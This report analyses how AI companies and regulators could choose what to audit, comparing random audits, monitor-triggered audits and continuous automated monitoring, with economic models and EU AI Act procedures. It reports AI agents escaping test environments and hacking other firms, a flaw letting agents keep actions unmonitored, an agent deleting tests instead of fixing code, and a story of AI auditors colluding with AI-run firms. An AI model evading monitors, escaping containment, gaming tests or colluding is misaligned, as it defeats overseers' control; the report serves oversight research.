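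If an audit costs $5,000 and catching a breach is worth $250,000, the equilibrium breach rate is 2%. If the cost of an audit doubles, the breach rate rises to 4%. A larger penalty has no effect on the breach rate in this model, because the auditor responds by doing fewer audits.

This happens because the auditor in the model decides afresh each time whether an audit is worth the money. An auditor who could commit to an audit chance slightly above *g*/(*g* + *P*) would give a calculating company no reason to commit breaches. But the auditor would then spend money year after year on audits that found nothing, and someone would probably suggest cutting them. A law or contract that fixed the number of random audits in advance would make them harder to cut.

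In 1989, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png analyzed a tax authority that can commit to a policy in advance and must pay to verify incomes. They showed that, under very general conditions, it should audit some tax returns at random and reward the people found to have told the truth. Auditing every suspicious return would deter lying more than necessary. If a 30% chance of an audit already makes a lie unprofitable, raising it to 100% more than triples the bill without making anyone more honest. Liars miss out on the reward, so the authority needs fewer audits to keep people honest.

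Random auditing can give some cases a higher chance of being checked than others. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider someone who divides a resource among people who all want as much as possible, and who can audit only a fixed number of them. In the best scheme, the auditor chooses at random from the people whose claims are above a cutoff. For an AI company, this might mean drawing mainly from cases in which a team would gain most from a false report, such as code changes it had labelled too minor for review.

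### Evidence from Indonesia and Brazil

These models assume that people know the odds and respond to them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from audits of local government.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken chose some subdistricts at random and told their 283 villages that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting. The villages learned this after receiving their funding but before construction began.

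To find out how much money had disappeared, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and measure the sand, rock and gravel. His team also surveyed local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to see how much material normally goes missing without theft. In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Estimates varied with the statistical method, but Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30% of the original level.

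Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only after the engineers had finished measuring. Each audit cost society about $500, including villagers' time and the economic cost of the taxes, and Olken estimated a net benefit of about $245.

Still, nearly a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and broken procedures, which rarely proved theft. Missing spending fell furthest, to about 6%, where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check.

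Olken's results are better evidence for auditing than for choosing audits at random. He chose the villages by chance, but each chosen village was then certain to be audited. The comparison villages faced a 4% chance of a random audit, and they lost more than a quarter of their money. That chance was too low to stop the theft, as the game would predict unless the penalty was at least 24 times the gain.

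Brazil is a closer match, because its government chose by lottery which municipalities to audit for their use of federal funds. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had already been audited with ones that had not, and the lottery made the two groups comparable. They found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. IDP, a Brazilian academic institute, reports in its summary *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* that the data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so auditors visited some more than once.

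The Brazilian figure is an 8% reduction in corruption, not eight percentage points, so the effect is much smaller than the one in Indonesia. But it may understate what the lottery achieved. The study measures the extra effect of having been audited, so it misses any corruption that was prevented in both groups because every municipality knew the lottery might pick it.

### Re-checking samples of training runs

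A company has few large training runs, but each one uses thousands of chips over weeks or months, and an inspector can sample from those chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how governments could use this kind of sampling to check that nobody is training large models in breach of agreed rules.

In his proposal, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The company keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it arrived at those weights. An inspector can pick some chips, retrieve their snapshots and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to check whether the weights match, since repeating a whole run would be far too expensive. The scheme does not apply to consumer devices and is designed to keep the company's models, data and training settings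 confidential.

The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends on the share used in a forbidden run and hardly at all on the total. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, and inspecting any one of those chips would reveal it, checking 299 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding the run, whether the company had 100,000 chips or a million. But the inspector needs to know about all the chips, so Shavit also calls for monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from stockpiling unrecorded ones.

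The full scheme depends on technology that isn't ready. Shavit listed several unsolved problems, including how to make the training records hard to fake. Nearly three years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that tracking of computing power was still too poor to rule out a secret training run. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could already pick jobs at random and ask what each was for, but would have to trust that the company hadn't altered the records.

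### Small fines, accidents and rare failures

Deterrence works badly when the law caps the fine. Illinois caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a breach saves a company $10 million, the chance of an audit has to reach 91% under the first cap, or 77% under the second, before the breach stops being profitable, so auditors would have to check most cases instead of a small sample.

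Penalties don't have to be fines, though. If a failed audit delays a release, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, and the delay costs the company $90 million, the necessary chance of an audit for the same breach falls to 10%. The company would have to agree to the delay, or a law would have to require it.

When an auditor can't check every team often enough to deter breaches, spreading audits evenly may be a mistake. Suppose that ten teams each produce 100 code changes, that breaches stop being worthwhile once the chance of an audit reaches 50%, and that the auditor can do 250 audits. Auditing a quarter of every team's changes would deter nobody. The auditor could instead pick five teams at random, announce their names and audit half of their changes. This would deter those five, although the other five could misbehave until the next draw.

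Many failures are accidents, which nobody chooses after weighing the penalty. The impossible tasks in OpenAI's hacking test are an example. Audits may still make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking and relied less on automated advice. Even if the threat of an audit has no effect, random audits find accidents as readily as deliberate breaches, and they show how common accidents are.

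Rare failures are a more serious problem for random auditing. If one of the 30,000 transcripts a company produces in a day records a model's serious attempt to escape its restrictions, an auditor who opens fifty at random has one chance in 600 of picking it. If there were one such transcript every day, the auditor would take 600 days on average to find the first. Larger penalties wouldn't improve those odds, and no realistic increase in the budget would improve them enough. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors need risk cues to find uncommon failures early. An auditor looking for that one transcript would do better to start by searching for features that distinguish it from the rest.

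## The case for following warning signs

Suppose that a company's AI agents complete 100,000 sessions in a month, each leaving a transcript, and that 20 of those sessions contain a serious problem. The auditor can do 500 detailed audits that month. If the auditor picks sessions at random, each has a 1 in 200 chance of being audited, so the auditor would find 0.1 problems a month on average, and none in about nine months out of ten.

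Now suppose that a monitor reads every session first, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It flags 12 of the 20 bad sessions and about 400 of the 99,980 sound ones. The auditor can check all 412, find the 12 bad sessions and have 88 audits left. Only 2.9% of the flagged sessions are bad, but the auditor still finds 120 times as many problems as by choosing sessions at random.

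When problems are rare and audits are expensive, even a weak warning sign helps a lot, because it lets the auditor skip most of the cases that are almost certainly fine.

### How much a weak sign helps

The table compares random choice with three monitors of different quality. If a monitor flags more sessions than the auditor can open, the auditor picks among the flagged sessions at random.

| Method | Sessions flagged | Precision | Audits used | Problems found on average |
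|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | none | – | 500 | 0.1 |
| 60% recall, 0.4% false positives | 412 | 2.9% | 412 | 12 |
| 60% recall, 4% false positives | 4,011 | 0.3% | 500 | 1.5 |
| 10% recall, 1% false positives | 1,002 | 0.2% | 500 | 1.0 |

The monitor in the last row misses 18 of the 20 bad sessions, and 499 of every 500 flags it raises are false alarms. An auditor who checked the sessions it flagged would still find ten times as many problems as one who chose sessions at random.

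This follows from Bayes' rule. Before any flag, the odds that a session is bad are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate. For the best monitor in the table, that ratio is 0.6/0.004 = 150, which raises the odds to about 1 to 33. Selecting cases by any sign that is more common among bad cases than sound ones is better than selecting them at random.

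The monitor with a 4% false-positive rate flags the same 12 bad sessions as the best monitor, but the auditor can check only one in eight of its flags and so misses most of the bad sessions. When there are more flags than the auditor can check, reducing false alarms usually helps more than raising recall. Raising this monitor's recall from 60% to 90% would increase the average number of bad sessions found from 1.5 to 2.2, while halving its false-positive rate would increase it to 3.0.

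The best monitor still outperforms random choice when screening is expensive. Under the earlier assumptions of $5,000 per audit and $2 per screening, finding a problem costs about $190,000 with the best monitor and $25 million with random choice. If screening cost $300 per session, as METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts did, the monitor's total cost would rise to about $32 million. Spending that amount on random audits would find 1.3 problems on average, instead of 12.

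The recall and false-positive rates here are invented, and a real monitor may do much worse on the problems that matter most. The example also assumes that a detailed audit always recognises a problem when there is one.

### Warning signs at an AI company

Monitors are only one source of warning signs. The table lists the main ones.

| Warning sign | What it might mean | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
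| A monitor's alert about an agent session | A model is getting around its restrictions | The company, or an auditor with access to the logs |
| Computing use that nobody can explain | An undeclared training run, or an intruder | The company, or a cloud provider |
| A release without the required safety sign-off | Managers are overriding the company's own rules | Company records or staff |
| Falling human review of code | Staff are approving work they don't understand | The company's code history |
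| A tip | Something that the records don't show | Employees, contractors and former staff |
| An incident report | A safeguard has already failed | The company, victims, customers or journalists |

An alert points to a particular session, which an auditor can open straight away. A falling review rate points only to a team or a type of work, and the auditor still has to choose which code changes to examine. Tips vary widely in how specific they are. An engineer might name the training run that worries her, or say only that people on her floor have stopped taking the safety process seriously.

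Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how a company could act on such signs. An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, so the managers whose work it examines are not in charge of it. Most of its audits follow a schedule, but some signs should lead to an unscheduled review. The examples in the paper include

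- a new class of jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, or a change in how reliably the model refuses harmful requests
- an anomaly in the company's monitoring or logs
- a decision to deploy a model without the required safety sign-offs.

An unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks and gives only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion based on less evidence than a full audit. Gomez and colleagues want companies to save these reviews for serious developments, because they take auditors away from planned work and add work for staff who may already be dealing with an incident.

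Warning signs can also change how often audits happen. In most industries, internal auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for things that change slowly, such as how the board oversees safety. They suggest auditing selected high-risk areas every three or six months after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in a model's abilities or the crossing of a danger threshold. For access controls and logging, they favour continuous automated checks.

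Annual audits are probably too infrequent to keep up with the models themselves. The paper cites an estimate that major new models come out about every 110 days, so a finding from last year's audit could describe a model three generations old. Even an eight-week review takes about half the time between releases.

A company can revise its audit plan more often than it carries out audits, because revising the plan mainly takes the head of internal audit's time, while each audit occupies a whole team. In the paper's illustrative plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, 100 days on the software that blocks harmful output and 80 days on its response to incidents. A company wouldn't want to spend 100 days on a risk that was its biggest worry last year but no longer is, and risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks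 in which people were closely directing its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

### Choosing which signs to follow

An auditor will usually have more warning signs than they can investigate, and some cases will take much longer than others. A flagged agent session might take a day to examine, while an unexplained training run might take a month to examine.

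Let *p* be the probability that a case contains a problem, *h* the harm that the auditor would avoid by finding it, and *c* the cost of the audit. On average, the audit avoids harm worth *p* × *h*. The auditor should rank cases by

*p* × *h* / *c*,

which is the expected harm avoided per dollar, and work down the list until the budget runs out.

If the auditor has chosen case A and left out case B, although B has the higher score, moving a dollar from A to B avoids more harm. The auditor can keep making such swaps until every chosen case scores at least as high as every case left out, which gives the same result as working down the list. In practice, the auditor can't buy part of an audit, so the last case on the list may not fit the budget. This matters little when each audit takes up a small part of the budget.

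The figures in the next table are invented, except the probabilities for agent sessions, which come from the best monitor above. Of the 99,588 sessions it didn't flag, 8 were bad, so an unflagged session had a 0.008% probability of being bad.

| Case | *p* | *h* | *c* | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release without a safety sign-off | 20% | $2 million | $50,000 | 8 |
| Flagged agent session | 3% | $1 million | $5,000 | 6 |
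| Unexplained computing job | 1% | $50 million | $100,000 | 5 |
| Unflagged agent session | 0.008% | $1 million | $5,000 | 0.016 |

With $150,000, the auditor should examine the release and 20 flagged sessions, which avoids an expected $1 million of harm. An auditor who ranked cases by *p* × *h* alone would examine the computing job and then the release, avoiding only $900,000. Internal auditors often rank risks by likelihood and impact, as Gomez and colleagues describe, so they could make this mistake if they ignored what each audit costs.

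An audit may prevent much less harm than the problem causes. When a company reports that an agent has broken into another firm's systems, there was clearly a problem, but an audit can only help to prevent the next one. An audit of a release planned for next week could still stop the release. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, says that regulators should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. The ranking rule supports her view, because a more capable model could do more harm and so scores higher even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

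The scores should change as results come in. If the first fifty flagged sessions of one kind turn out harmless, the other sessions of that kind become less suspicious. If one session shows that agents have been coordinating, every session in contact with it moves up the list. An auditor who worked through the original ranking without updating it would waste much of the budget.

The rule's main weakness is that some of its inputs are guesses. After a few hundred audits, an auditor knows fairly well how often a given type of alert is right, but nobody has similar experience with secret training runs. If the probability for the computing job were 0.1% instead of 1%, its score would fall from 5 to 0.5, and the audit would cost twice the harm it is expected to avoid. The rule also counts only the problem an audit finds as a benefit, so it would never justify the random sample of unflagged sessions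 that an auditor needs to estimate recall.

### What economic theory says about triggered audits

The ranking rule assumes that the probability of a problem doesn't depend on how auditors choose cases. But people who want to hide something may adapt to the auditors' method. Economists have studied triggered audits with this in mind since at least 1979, when Robert Townsend published a model of "costly state verification".

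In Townsend's model, one person knows how well a project turned out, and another can find out only by paying for an inspection. A loan is the standard example. If the lender has to decide on inspections by a fixed rule, the best contract works like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum when profits are high enough, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

The lender inspects when a borrower reports poor results because falsely reporting them is the only lie that would save the borrower money. The same reasoning suggests that auditors should check the claims that would earn an AI company lighter treatment. A company's claim that its new model falls just below the threshold for stricter safeguards deserves an audit more than an admission that the model is above it.

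In 1985, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde applied similar reasoning to income tax. They compared a tax agency that audits returns at random with one that audits every return with a reported income below a cutoff and ignores the rest. In their model, the cutoff rule always does at least as well for the agency as random audits. Its drawback is that people who earn more than the cutoff have no reason to report more than the cutoff. But the agency spends nothing on auditing returns with a high reported income.

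Both models assume that an audit reveals the truth and that the auditor sticks to an announced policy, even when the audits stop catching anyone. The trigger for an audit is also much clearer in the models than most signs at an AI company, since a tax return gives an exact income, while a monitor's alert may have nothing to do with what anyone intended. Neither result means that auditors should open every suspicious case, because Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that auditing a random share of them can be enough to deter lying.

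Winston Harrington added the idea of watching past offenders more closely. In a 1988 paper, he tried to explain why most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected them and hardly ever fined them. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects firms with a good record. When it catches one breaking the rules, it moves that firm into a second group that faces frequent inspections and heavier penalties. The firm can return only after an inspection finds it in compliance. Firms then obey the rules partly to avoid the second group or to get out of it.

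This is especially useful when the law limits fines, as it does in Illinois. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine could deter a $10 million breach only if the chance of an audit was at least 91%. If being caught once also costs the company $29 million in extra audits and delayed releases, a 25% chance is enough.

Harrington's approach works only if the offender is still there to watch. A power plant stays in place for decades, but an AI company may replace a model within months, and the new model may not share the old one's faults. An auditor would probably do better to keep records on teams, types of task and the company as a whole rather than on individual models.

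*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who must divide attention between targets of different value. Its main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The auditor can examine only one of many targets and chooses each with some probability. The employee learns these probabilities, perhaps because the hospital publishes them, and then picks the target that offers the most. Theorists call this a Stackelberg game because the auditor commits to a strategy first and the employee responds to it.

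In a simplified version, the attacker's expected gain from each target is calculated as in the inspection game, but the gain and the chance of an audit differ between targets. Suppose that the penalty is $1 million, that tampering with the monitoring software is worth $3 million to the attacker, and that falsifying a routine test is worth $1 million. If the auditor always examines the monitoring software, the attacker falsifies the test and gains $1 million. If the auditor chooses between them by coin toss, the attacker tampers with the monitoring software and still has an expected gain of $1 million. If the auditor examines the monitoring software two-thirds of the time and the test one-third of the time, the expected gain from either attack falls to about $333,000.

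Blocki and colleagues show that the same pattern appears in the general model. Under the best strategy, targets that aren't tempting enough get no audits, and every other target leaves the attacker with exactly the same expected gain as the one the attacker chooses. Always examining the top of the list would therefore be a mistake against someone who is trying to avoid detection. Warning signs should raise a case's chance of an audit, while leaving some chance for the other tempting cases. Strict ranking makes more sense for accidents, which don't move elsewhere when auditors look for them.

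The auditor in this model also chooses how harshly to punish, and harsher punishment has a downside. Large fines at a hospital may leave staff frightened and less productive. At an AI company, harsh punishment might also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, which would remove one of the best warning signs.

Later papers relax some of the model's assumptions. *Audit Games* allows a single audit, while *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) considers several auditors, each of whom can examine only certain targets because their expertise or authority is limited. This is closer to auditing an AI company, where a specialist in biological weapons may be of little help with code. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) covers situations where many different people may break the rules at once. Their choices can settle into more than one stable pattern, and the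 paper designs the auditor's strategy to perform as well as possible in the worst of these patterns.

Another assumption, that the auditor knows what each attack is worth to the attacker, is harder to remove. *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) points out that complete information of this kind is difficult to get in real audits. It is even harder to get when the possible attacker is an AI model, whose goals may be unclear even to its developer. Blocki and colleagues also assume that someone outside, such as a government or a journalist, discovers the attacks that the auditor misses. At an AI company, some of those attacks may never be discovered.

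### Audits that start from complaints

Regulators in other industries rely heavily on warning signs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares American audit systems in fields from aviation to children's products. Some cover everyone, such as nursing home inspections, while others start from complaints, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's whistleblower programme and the Food and Drug Administration's audits of clinical trials. Public agencies are more likely to base inspections on a complaint or a rough estimate of risk, because they don't have enough staff to inspect everyone.

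The FDA also collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices already on the market. If a product attracts repeated complaints, the agency reviews it again. A single report may mean very little, since the patient might have become ill for another reason, but a cluster of reports about one product is harder to dismiss. Raji and colleagues suggest a similar national system for AI, in which outsiders could report harm and regulators could use the reports to decide what to audit.

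Complaints have been informative in some fields. In one analysis the paper cites, complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But complaints depend on who is willing to make them. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets, so a city that repairs only what people complain about will neglect those neighbourhoods. Similarly, a contractor hired by an AI company for three months may be less willing to report a problem than a senior researcher who could easily find another job. If auditors ranked teams by the number of tips, they might overlook the teams where people were most afraid to report problems.

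Victims may also not know whom to complain about. Raji and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose where they use algorithms, which makes it hard to trace harm to its source. A firm that finds an intruder in its systems may similarly not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone which company was running it.

Finally, complaints and notices take time to check. The paper describes a study of restaurants which found that inspectors spent so much effort checking whether the restaurants' compliance notices were accurate that they had less time for actual hazards. An AI auditor with hundreds of vague tips could have the same problem, and would need some way to screen the tips too.

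### The EU's alert procedure

The European Union's AI Act includes a triggered audit. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel must give its reasons for suspecting that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

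Article 92 then allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In this report's terms, the panel does the screening, the alert is a flag and the evaluation is a detailed audit. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. The Commission can also evaluate a model without an alert if a company's answers to a formal request for information are insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

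By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert or that the Commission had begun an evaluation under Article 92. The procedure was still new. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August.

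On 29 August the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel contributed some of these questions, which covered every breach of containment, any effects in the EU and what the companies had since changed. It doesn't mention an alert, although the panel could conceivably have issued one confidentially.

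Strictly speaking, the Commission's requests for information come before an investigation, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls them one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that such requests are always the first step and that an investigation could follow. So warning signs led the Commission to look more closely at two companies, but by a simpler route than the one in Article 90.

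It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers believe it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, an alert about an unreleased model might not lead to any action. That would be a serious gap, because an unreleased model powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

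Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes separate channels for sending tips to the AI Office. People who work with a model's developer, including contractors, can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect its developer has broken the rules. Members of the public have a complaints form too, but it isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the obligations of developers of general-purpose models, so they would have to report a frontier developer's suspected violations another way.

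### When the company produces the signals

One objection to following warning signs is that most of them come from the company under audit. Its software raises the alerts, its engineers decide what to log, and its managers decide what counts as an incident. A company that wanted fewer audits could make its monitors less sensitive or its logs less detailed.

The EU's experience shows that regulators can lack a full picture of incidents even when companies cooperate. In the summer, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the hacking incidents before the public knew (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). But in November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes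 com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

Incomplete signs can still be far better than none. In the example of 100,000 sessions, the best monitor leads the auditor to 12 problems, while random choice finds 0.1. The company would have to suppress more than 99% of the correct flags before random choice did better. If it suppressed half of them, the auditor would still find six problems. But this calculation overstates the value of the flags, because a company that hides flags will hide the most damaging ones first, and the six problems the auditor finds might be the least important of the twelve.

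An auditor can reduce the company's influence over the evidence by screening the raw records directly. In the Hugging Face investigation, a simple search for agents that had used the message board roughly tripled the share of the relevant activity that METR could see. OpenAI's first selection was narrower, though the company may not have intended to hide anything.

A lack of warnings can also be a warning sign. If a monitor normally raises 400 alerts a month and suddenly raises 20, while the agents are as busy as before, the auditor should find out why. The agents might have improved, or somebody might have changed a setting. The auditor should also look into missing logs, or a large team that never reports a mistake. A company can suppress an alert fairly easily, but it is harder to keep all its records looking normal afterwards.

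A company has the least control over warning signs that come from outside it. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people are far more likely to pay the tax they owe when banks and employers report their income than when they report it themselves. Cloud providers could similarly report how much computing power an AI company has bought, and an auditor could compare this with the company's list of training runs. Firms that an AI agent has attacked can supply their logs. These sources work well for detecting training runs and break-ins, but they reveal almost nothing about a skipped safety review, which only insiders are likely to notice.

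Regulators can also penalize false answers and rely less on the company's word. The European Commission can fine companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In May 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission still depended on developers to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By September, it was building its own secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely only on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

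None of these measures helps with a problem that leaves no sign or that the company doesn't know about. In the example, the best monitor misses eight of the 20 bad sessions. If the auditor used the 88 leftover audits on a random sample of the 99,588 unflagged sessions, the chance of finding even one of those eight would be less than 1%.

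## The case for continuous coverage, by machines and by auditors inside the company

Random audits and triggered audits both leave most cases unexamined, so some people conclude that auditors shouldn't start by choosing cases. One proposal is to have AI systems read everything. Another is to have outside auditors work inside the company for months, so they learn how it operates and where its problems are likely to be.

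### How machines can read everything

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that keeps failing its tests. The company's software logs every command the agent runs, every file it changes and the reasoning it writes down. A second AI model reads this log, with instructions on what to look for, such as attempts to switch off a safeguard. It gives the session a score from 0 to 100 and flags the lines that raised the score. If the agent deleted the tests instead of repairing the program, the session might score 70. Every session above an agreed score goes to a person, who reads the flagged lines and decides whether to start a detailed audit. If the alarm was false, the company can change the second model's instructions.

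A company can also review transcripts in stages, using a better reader for each smaller set. Having a small model read 30,000 transcripts a day at $2 each would cost $60,000. A stronger model could then reread the most suspicious 1% as thoroughly as METR's agents read the Hugging Face transcripts, at $300 each, for another $90,000. People could audit the worst 30 at $5,000 each, for another $150,000. The total is $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year, and half of it pays for people to audit one transcript in a thousand. The largest AI companies could afford this, but it is more than METR raised in its 2026 funding drive.

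So far this is only large-scale screening. Supporters of continuous coverage can make the stronger claim that the machine's reading is itself an examination, so a session with a low score has been checked and cleared. The audit budget would hardly matter if the model judged every session as well as an expert would. But if its judgment is much worse, the auditor still has to choose which of its verdicts to check.

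Machine reading has other advantages even if its verdicts are unreliable. It can raise an alarm while someone can still stop the agent. It can also compare thousands of sessions and detect that agents in different places are passing each other messages. When someone discovers a new kind of failure, a company that has kept its logs can search them again. OpenAI spent months after the summer's incidents reviewing what its agents had done and notifying the organisations affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

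Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as part of auditing, and the tools for it are already in use. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model searches a collection of transcripts for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their own agents, and each has let outsiders look for weaknesses in its monitoring system.

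A company's monitoring of its own agents is an internal control, not an audit. The company chooses the model that reads the logs, writes its instructions and sets the score at which a person gets involved. An outside auditor could run a separate reader on the same logs or test the company's reader. Either way, someone independent has to check how well the automated reader works.

In the Hugging Face investigation, AI agents were good at tracing messages to their source but much worse at explaining what they had found. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators also acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. This suggests that machines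 can already do much of an auditor's searching, but that auditors shouldn't treat a low score from a machine as clearance.

### Who audits the automated auditors?

Better models will make better auditors, but they will also do more of the work that needs auditing. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined where this could lead in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which AI systems run factories and investors rely on audits produced by other AI systems. Then people discover that a factory colluded with its auditors to look successful on paper when it wasn't, so they start auditing the auditors. This helps for a while, but the firms and their reports become too complicated for people to follow, and eventually only machines can judge whether a report is true.

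Christiano didn't mean this as a forecast, and he made the alignment problem somewhat harder in the story than he expected it to be in reality. Still, the factory and the auditor can collude without exchanging a message. If investors reward the factory for good results and the auditor for reports that investors find convincing, both systems benefit from a convincing report of good results.

An AI-run firm would also lack much of what auditors now depend on. It might have no worried engineer to send a tip and no one to interview about why a decision was made. Its records would all come from the systems under audit. If the auditor ran on the same model as the firm's managers, it might share their goals or at least their blind spots. Frontier AI companies are far from this because people still run them, but as agents take over tasks from employees, fewer people can tell an auditor what happened.

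*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from May 2026, describes how AI systems doing safety research may make systematic errors that nobody detects, even when no system is trying to deceive anyone. An automated auditor might, for example, treat deleted logs as routine tidying. It would make the same mistake in all 30,000 sessions, and its results would look reassuringly consistent. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

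One reply is to use several different auditors. If three AI auditors each miss 20% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of problems get past all three. But suppose 15% of problems are of a kind that none of them can recognise, and only their other mistakes are unrelated. Then slightly more than 15% get past all three, so the second and third auditors add little. Models from different developers would probably share fewer blind spots than three copies of one model, but they learn from much of the same text and may still share many.

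People can also check some of the automated auditors' work. Finding a rare bad session by chance takes a huge number of random audits, but catching an automated auditor that writes misleading reports may take very few. If 5% of its reports are seriously misleading, a person who checks 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the person can tell that the report is misleading. Buck Shlegeris argues that experts could judge most AI work if they had enough hours. If he is right, a modest number of careful human checks can keep several layers of automated auditors honest. If he is wrong, as he would be in the last part of Christiano's story, adding another layer of machines doesn't help.

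A third reply is to plant known problems in the logs and count how many the automated auditor finds. If it finds 90 of 100, its true recall on problems like these is probably between 82% and 95%. That estimate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that people have thought to plant. For example, the test would reveal that an auditor ignores deleted logs only if somebody had thought to delete some.

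Attacking the monitoring system directly can reveal problems that planted cases don't. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The evaluators also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

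The first flaw is a particular problem for complete coverage, because a machine that reads every log will still miss actions that never reach it, and its statistics won't show that anything is missing. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they haven't verified this. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during their visit, so the findings cover the system only up to 21 July. Still, two people found serious gaps in three weeks, and they needed access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and technical staff to do it.

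### Why put auditors inside?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release, with much the same access that customers have. These tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal little about whether staff read the monitor's alerts or what the model's agents do inside the company.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for months with access close to an employee's. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Jacob Charnock, Sophie Williams and colleagues argue that this arrangement allows deeper and more flexible assessments, because an evaluator who notices something odd can follow it up without negotiating for more documents. It can also be safer for the company. The METR and Redwood researchers, for instance, worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building.

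Charnock and colleagues want companies to start immediately with three subjects: how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. They recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Between yearly audits, the monitoring system could change and its old flaws could return in a new form.

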